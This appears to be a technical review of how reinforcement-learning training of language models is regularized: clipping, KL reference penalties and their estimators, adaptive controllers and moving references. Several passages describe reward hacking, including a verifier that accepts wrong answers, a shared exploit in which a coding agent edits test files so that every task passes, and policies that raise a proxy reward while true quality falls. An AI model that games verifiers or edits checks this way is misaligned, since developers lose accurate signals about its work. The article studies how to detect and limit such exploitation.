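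Lambert argues that drift from the sampling policy has become the main cause of failure for agents that use tools. In the terminal-agent experiments behind TMax, instability grew once a task took more than 10 turns and did not occur below 5. In longer tasks, the policy is more likely to change while responses are still in progress, and small numerical mismatches can affect more tokens.

When developers reuse each batch, clipping alone may be too weak. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO on tasks where the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO worked with clipping plus a penalty of 0.04 for divergence from the sampling policy, but without the penalty, errors increased over training. That penalty limits each step, so this result does not support restoring a penalty for divergence from a fixed reference policy.

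Removing the reference penalty during reinforcement learning can also postpone the correction to a later stage. After its main training stages, *GLM-5* goes through a final one that replaces the advantage of each token with

log( π_teacher / π )

where the teacher is a checkpoint from the end of an earlier stage. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is −KL(π‖π_teacher), so the final stage is a reference penalty with no reward. The developers use it to recover skills that later stages had eroded, taking each teacher's prompts from that teacher's own training data. This repairs forgetting but not exploitation, because a teacher that has learned an exploit passes it on.

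### Verifiers as proxies

A test suite may accept a program that works only on the visible tests, and an answer checker rewards a correct result even if the reasoning is invalid. Some verifiers are learned models. In *GLM-5*'s reasoning stage, for example, AI judges supplied some of the pass-or-fail rewards.

Developers can prevent some errors through the design of the problems and the reward. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can read reliably. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies the accuracy reward by the formatting reward, so a neatly formatted wrong answer earns nothing. In the GSM8K runs described earlier, the two rewards were added, so a policy could give up accuracy and still collect almost all the formatting points.

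Researchers disagree about how the remaining verifier errors affect training. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe two groups of results. In the first, errors do little harm. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that errors merely slow training if the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues found that verifier noise of up to 20% changed the validation reward by less than one point. Chuyifei Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened test suites for code suggests that the base model already wrote the wrong programs that the trained model produced.

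In the second group, training amplifies exploits. Khalifa and colleagues found that when about 1% of a model's fine-tuning data demonstrated an exploit, reinforcement learning made it common. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what determines the outcome.

### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues therefore built a setting small enough for exact calculation. The 64 prompts are products of two numbers from 2 to 9, and each response is one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The researchers could compute the probability it gave every response to every prompt at every step, with no sampling error.

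For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one chosen wrong one. The researchers varied how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The verifier's error rate is the same in every case, so a standard audit that counts errors could not distinguish them. Before reinforcement learning, the model was correct 44.1% of the time. Of the answers the verifier accepted, 12.8% were wrong, averaged over prompts.

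#### What the optimum predicts

Because accepted answers all earn the same reward, the penalized optimum keeps them in their original proportions at every β. The share of wrong answers among them should therefore stay at 12.8%, and the researchers confirmed this numerically. *Rate or Fate?* similarly finds that a penalty on the overall split between good and bad answers changes the total share of bad ones but not the mix among them.

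A common measure of exploitation, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can hide this when it is pooled across prompts. Suppose 80% of the model's answers to an easy prompt pass, and 5% of those are wrong, while 10% of its answers to a hard prompt pass, and half of those are wrong. The pooled share is then 10%. If training makes every answer pass without changing the share of wrong answers on either prompt, the pooled share rises to 27.5%, entirely because answers to the hard prompt now make up more of the accepted answers. In the multiplication setting, this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points, so Li and colleagues averaged the share over prompts instead.

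#### What ordinary training does

Results from ordinary training fell both above and below the prediction. The researchers trained for 400 steps without a penalty and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of accepted answers that were wrong, for the Adam optimizer at four learning rates.

| Learning rate | Different wrong answer for each prompt | Same wrong answer for all prompts | Verifier reward in the second case |
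|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | 1.000 |

At each of these learning rates, training favored the shared error more than the scattered ones, but whether either kind grew depended on the rate. The growth could not be detected from the verifier's reward, which was almost perfect in every run with a shared error. The +2.8 at a rate of 0.001 is an average over seeds whose final wrong shares ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median seed ended below its starting point.

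Plain gradient descent and GRPO with eight sampled responses per prompt showed the same pattern. With GRPO, the share of wrong answers fell by 10 points when the errors were scattered and rose by 66 points when all prompts shared one error. With plain gradient descent, accuracy fell to zero when the error was shared.

With exact updates, a smaller step size only makes training move through the same sequence of policies more slowly. In this experiment, however, a learning rate of 0.0003 brought the reward almost to its maximum but produced a very different policy from a rate of 0.003. This suggests that limiting each step could affect exploitation, but the experiment's GRPO runs made one update per batch and did not use clipping.

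#### Why shared errors spread

The explanation lies in the weights that all prompts share. Let V be the share of the model's answers that pass, and let u be the share of prompts that accept a particular wrong answer. On a prompt that accepts it, the answer has an advantage of 1 − V. On a prompt that rejects it, the advantage is −V. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and each prompt's updates affect the others equally, the net push is proportional to

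u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

When half of all answers pass, an error that the verifier accepts on a quarter of the prompts gets a push of −0.25, and one that it accepts on every prompt gets +0.5. As training raises the pass rate V, an error must be accepted more often to get a positive push, so an error can spread early in a run and become less common later.

Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network to check that sharing one was responsible. The number of prompts with the same error then made almost no difference. Even when all prompts had the same error, the wrong share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9%.

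The formula explains results better than it predicts them. For individual prompts, a slightly refined version correctly predicted the direction of the push from other prompts only 53% of the time, about chance. A version that used the model's actual probabilities and the measured influence between prompts was right 70% of the time. The probabilities matter because a model often makes a given mistake mainly on certain prompts. In the main experiment, when a quarter of the prompts accepted an error, they accounted for 68% of the model's total probability of making it. The prompts that rejected the error therefore gave training little opportunity to make it less likely.

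#### Adding a reference penalty

When each prompt had a different error, training without the reference penalty nearly eliminated wrong answers. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 reversed this improvement, returning the share of wrong answers to the reference model's level and lowering accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

About two thirds of this loss comes from restoring the reference's mix of accepted answers. If 12.8% of accepted answers are wrong, a policy whose answers always pass is correct 87.2% of the time. The other 5 points come from wrong answers that the verifier rejects, some of which the policy still gives under such a strong penalty. A weaker penalty could avoid losing those 5 points.

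Li and colleagues tested the penalty only at a learning rate of 0.001, where the shared error grew little on average. At 0.003, without a penalty, the shared error grew to about 73% of accepted answers. The penalized optimum would bring that share back to 12.8%, so the penalty that did harm with scattered errors should help a great deal with the shared error at this rate. A developer would need to know which kind of error the verifier makes before choosing β, and the reward curve does not show this.

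#### Which errors to fix

In another test, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one unique to that prompt. The researchers compared removing the shared wrong answer with removing all the unique ones, each of which eliminated 64 mistakes. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the unique ones. At 0.003, the gap widened to 38 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so monitoring the reward would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

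### Evidence from larger models

Li and colleagues suggest that the same difference might explain the conflicting studies of language models. The mistakes in Zhang's leaky test suites are specific to each task, whereas the exploit that Khalifa and colleagues studied edits the test file and works on every task. This is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely the errors are shared in those settings. The multiplication model also had its errors planted during supervised training, so it did not have to discover them. In a language model, a shared exploit would be a behavior, such as overwriting a test file, rather than one fixed string.

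The coding studies, as Li and colleagues describe them, vary the tests or the model's earlier training data, so they do not show what effect β or clipping would have. In the loophole experiments mentioned earlier, a KL penalty barely helped. The exploits in those experiments earned high rewards across many different rule systems, so they are closer to a shared error than to scattered ones.

Evidence on run length is mostly observational. Lambert presents as healthy a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained at β = 0 for about a million responses. Its reward climbed while its KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. *GLM-4.5* reports no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly 1,000 steps of instruction-following training that combined fixed rules, a learned reward model and an AI critic. The model's score on a separate instruction-following benchmark improved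 along with the reward, which is better evidence than the reward alone. But each result comes from a single run with one combination of rewards, and neither shows whether a longer run would have stayed healthy.

A more direct test would train a coding model on tests with known gaps and score it on a complete test suite not used in training. Some gaps would be specific to one task, and others, such as permission to edit the test file, could be exploited on every task. Researchers could then vary β, the clipping range and the number of training steps separately. If the multiplication results carry over, a reference penalty should help most with gaps shared by every task and do harm when the gaps are specific to single tasks.

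## Settings and sensitivity

Developers have to choose settings for each of these limits. Some bad choices are easy to spot because training becomes unstable or the proxy reward stops rising. With others, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, and developers can detect the problem only with a held-out measure of quality.

### Clip range, learning rate and updates per batch

The main settings of a per-step limit depend on one another. Suppose PPO clips ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2, and each gradient update makes a favored token 5% more likely. After four updates on the same batch, the token's ratio is 1.22. Clipping therefore has no effect with four updates per batch, but with eight it blocks the last four. If a lower learning rate reduces each increase to 1%, the ratio passes 1.2 only after 19 updates, so clipping has no effect in either case. With a single update per batch,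 the learning rate alone determines the size of the step.

Stale data has much the same effect as extra updates. Large training systems often generate responses while the policy is changing, so a response may come from a policy many updates old. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a reference penalty and stable with a well-implemented one at β = 0.005. A reference penalty can therefore partly make up for a per-step limit that is too loose.

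Developers can tune the limit for stability without seeing the true reward. Gradients become erratic and the proxy reward may collapse if the limit is too loose, while the proxy reward rises slowly if it is too tight.

Settings that reduce exploitation are harder to find. In *ODIN* and in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, a narrower clipping range helped slightly or not at all. A lower learning rate stabilized two of Çağatan and Akgün's three models, and in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment it kept a shared error from taking over, though the verifier's reward barely changed. These are small experiments, but they suggest that the learning rate deserves at least as much attention as the clipping range.

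### β and the scale of the reward

The best β depends on how wrong the proxy is, which developers don't know. If the proxy is almost the true reward, a penalty mostly does harm. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with a program that checked the final answer, and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Accuracy fell as β rose, both on mathematics and on college science questions not used in training. On a code-reasoning task, training with no penalty beat β = 0.1. If the policy can exploit the proxy, some penalty may help, but developers can't tell how much from the proxy reward, because it usually falls as β rises in either case.

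The scale of the reward matters as much as β, because doubling every reward halves the effective β. A β of 0.1 for rubric scores from 0 to 1 is equivalent to a β of 1 for the same scores multiplied by 10, so a β copied from another project means little without that project's reward scale.

Normalization can change the penalty's effective strength during a run. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation σ and normally adds the penalty separately, so the effective coefficient in the original reward units is βσ. In the earlier example, two of eight responses earn a reward of 1, σ is 0.43, and β = 0.1 acts like 0.043. Later, all eight responses may score between 0.70 and 0.73, with a σ of 0.01. The same β then acts like 0.001. Differences that may be noise in the judge now count as much as the earlier difference between 0 and 1. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward before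 normalizing, the division rescales both equally.

Some per-step penalties also depend on the reward scale. Suppose an algorithm subtracts (c/2)·(r − 1)² from r · A, where r is the probability ratio, A the advantage and c a fixed coefficient. The best ratio is 1 + A/c, so doubling the advantage doubles the best ratio's distance from 1. Yao and colleagues recommend multiplying the penalty by |A|, which keeps the best ratio the same at any reward scale. PPO's clipping range already doesn't depend on the reward scale.

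### Choice of reference and KL direction

Developers can check the reference without knowing the trained policy's true reward, because the reference doesn't change and people can rate its outputs before training starts. A strong penalty is harmful if the reference is poor. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with an image generator in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. Image generators of this kind usually run with guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, and produce much weaker images without it. To save computation, they trained the policy without guidance. They used the guided original model as the reference, because the unguided one, though the obvious choice, would have pulled the policy toward poor images.

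The order of the two policies in the KL divergence has a large effect on rare exploits. With the usual KL(trained‖reference), the optimum is the reward-tilted reference. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum for the opposite order, KL(reference‖trained):

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The next table applies both formulas to an exploit that scores 1 point above every other response.

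| Exploit's probability under the reference | β | Share with KL(trained‖reference) | Share with KL(reference‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 2% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.0007% | 50% |

KL(reference‖trained) averages over the reference's responses, so it penalizes the policy for dropping them but barely penalizes it for adding new ones. Once a rare exploit's reward lead over other responses exceeds β, the exploit makes up about 1 − β/lead of the policy's responses. Its rarity still makes it harder to find but no longer limits how common it becomes. Some developers use this direction of KL unintentionally because of how their software estimates and applies the penalty.

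### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate KL from the responses they sample. Let ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) for a response y sampled from the policy π. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators:

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

In the bullet example from the first section, the policy uses bullets 50% of the time and the reference uses them 10% of the time, so the true KL is 0.51 nats.

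| Estimator | Bulleted response (ρ = 0.2) | Other response (ρ = 1.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The k1 estimator is right on average but can be negative for a single response. The k2 estimator is never negative but is biased when the policies are far apart. The k3 estimator is never negative and is also right on average. It adds ρ − 1 to k1, which doesn't change the mean because ρ averages 1 over the policy's responses.

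Schulman compared the estimators' noise on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single estimate was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. Measuring the KL to within about 10% would therefore take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the distributions are further apart, with a KL of 0.5, k1 needs 400 samples and k3 about 290, while k2 overestimates the KL by 25%. The choice of estimator matters most for small divergences, such as those between successive policies. When the policies differ greatly, k3 can also become very noisy, because ρ has no upper limit.

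These properties hold only if the samples come from the policy. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the average of k3 is still a divergence but no longer estimates either KL. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise in KL estimates by Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average.

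### Reward or loss

An accurate estimate of KL can still give the wrong gradient. The policy affects an estimator's average over sampled responses by determining both how often each response appears and what value the estimator gives it. If developers subtract the estimate from the reward, the update accounts only for the first effect, whereas if they add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it, the update accounts only for the second, because the software can't differentiate through sampling.

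With k1, the second effect averages to zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds only noise. Tang and Munos show that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(reference‖trained) instead of the intended KL(trained‖reference). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that k2 in the loss gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

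Each version multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a weight. The next table compares the versions for a reference that uses bullets 10% of the time. The last two columns give the weight on a bulleted response minus the weight on any other response, so bullets become rarer when the difference is positive.

| Estimator and place | Weight | Policy uses bullets 50% of the time | Policy uses bullets 1% of the time |
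|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | log(π/π_ref) | 2.2 | −2.4 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − π_ref/π | 1.6 | −9.1 |
| k3 in the reward | k3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

A working penalty should make bullets rarer when the policy uses them more than the reference model does, and more common when it uses them less. With k3 in the reward, the penalty makes bullets rarer in the second case too, because k3 is large whenever the two models' probabilities differ greatly, whichever is higher.

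PPO typically puts k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss. GRPO's penalty is weak against an exploit that has already spread. If an exploit goes from one in a million responses to half of them, the correct weight is 13, but the weight from k3 in the loss can never exceed 1. Liu and colleagues note that this weakening often occurs late in training. When a response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, the weight from k3 has no limit. DeepSeek corrected this problem for V3.2.

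#### Training results

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, in the same mathematics runs as their β sweep. Training was unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss, and it collapsed partly or completely at every β with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, the relative gains in accuracy from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 16% and 4% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

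Using an estimator in both the reward and the loss accounts for both effects. In a shorter test at β = 0.1, using k3 in both places also did better than using it in the loss alone, which supports the view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, where training became unstable with k1 but stayed stable with k2.

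When two versions are compared at the same β, a difference in results could come from a better gradient or from a weaker or stronger penalty. Tang and Munos instead plotted reward against KL while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The curves for the correct gradient and for k3 in the loss were similar at several values of β, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The two models started far apart, and k3 in the loss reduced the intended KL only slightly. These results suggest that the choice matters most in long runs that move far from the reference. All the tests measured accuracy or divergence, so the size of its effect on exploitation is still a prediction from the mathematics.

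Two further errors especially affect language models. Many programs compute the penalty one token at a time in the loss. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores how a token changes the KL of everything after it. For example, an opening token that leads into a table gets no penalty for the unusual text that follows. The other error arises when a program makes several updates per batch, because the later updates use samples from a slightly older policy. A penalty in PPO's reward is automatically multiplied by the probability ratio that corrects for this, but Liu and colleagues report that programs commonly leave the ratio out when the penalty is in the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which correction each version needs.

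Developers can fix all these problems without knowing the true reward, because the correct gradient follows from the objective. When each batch is used for only one update, including the k1 estimate of the KL penalty in the reward is a sound default.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

A controller replaces the choice of β with the choice of a target divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used this rule, with the measured KL and the target in nats:

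e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps this error at 0.2 and raises β by 2%. Like any fixed KL budget, the target removes the dependence on reward scale.

The cap slows the controller, which needs about 35 updates to double β. In the earlier example, an exploit could grow from 0.1% to half of all responses in that many updates under PPO's clipping. A faster controller reacts sooner but also responds more to noise in the KL estimate. Changing the controller's speed doesn't help developers choose the target. That exploit's growth adds only 2.8 nats, well within a target of 10. Developers can verify that a controller holds its target, but they need a held-out measure of quality to know whether the target is right.

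Zhu and colleagues instead scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and multiply each image's penalty coefficient by its reward, so an image that scores 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty. The policy can then change quickly where it performs badly and has less freedom where it already scores well, which is also where exploits appear. In their tests, this sped up training with little visible loss of quality, though they judged quality in that comparison mainly from sample images. The rule gives the same penalty to a good image and an exploit with the same score. This is cruder than *GARDO*, which aims the penalty at samples whose proxy reward looks misleading.

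### Stopping thresholds and moving references

For early stopping, the choice of signal to monitor matters more than the threshold, because no threshold on the proxy reward shows when the true reward peaks. With a held-out judge, developers can score one checkpoint several times to estimate the noise, then use that estimate to decide how many declines to wait for before stopping. They can do this without the true reward, but they have to trust that the judge's errors differ from the proxy's.

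With a moving reference, developers have to choose the update rate together with β, because frequent resets weaken the penalty. The TR-DPO results showed that the best interval also varies between models. The policy trained by He et al. wrote needlessly long answers when nothing pulled it toward the initial policy. They call the trade-off between staying near the initial policy and staying near the current one under-explored.

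Zhu and colleagues use a moving average, in which the new reference is η · old reference + (1 − η) · policy. The weight of the old reference halves after about 7 updates with η = 0.9, and after about 69 with η = 0.99. When they let the reference follow the policy quickly, the text-recognition reward rose sooner, but the KL from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which earned the reward but left out the rest of the scene. In this case, the problem was visible in the KL from the original model but not in the reward, so that KL is worth tracking even when the penalty uses a different reference.

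A moving reference also caused a problem because their method compares the reward with β · log(policy/reference), which is close to zero if the reference follows the policy too closely. They therefore generate images with a separate model that follows the policy quickly and let the reference follow more slowly.

The full method, which also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Its score from ImageReward, a preference model not used in training, stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, a related method with a moving reference, reached 97% accuracy, but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81, so a developer who tuned for text accuracy alone would have picked the worse model.

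### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Settings | What it bounds | Typical failure when too loose | Typical failure when too tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | Clip range or KL limit, learning rate, updates per batch | Movement from the sampling policy in one update, only loosely with clipping | Unstable training; exploits spread before anyone notices | Slow learning; useful rare tokens hardly grow |
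| Fixed reference penalty | β, reward scale, reference, KL direction, estimator and its place | Total divergence, through a cost that reward can outweigh | The policy exploits the proxy | Little improvement; the reference's faults remain |
| KL target with a controller | Target, speed of adjustment | Total divergence, approximately | Exploits fit within the target | Good changes do not fit within the target |
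| Early stopping | Signal, threshold, time between checks | Total movement during the run | The true reward falls before the run ends | The run ends before the peak or at a temporary dip |
| Moving reference | Reset interval or mixture weight, β | Divergence from a recent policy | Unlimited drift; a reset can lock in an exploit | Training stalls, as with a strong fixed penalty |
| Regularizer for unreliable rewards | Strength, cutoff for doubtful scores | Reliance on doubtful scores, not distance | The policy learns from wrong scores | The method blocks or reverses correct updates |
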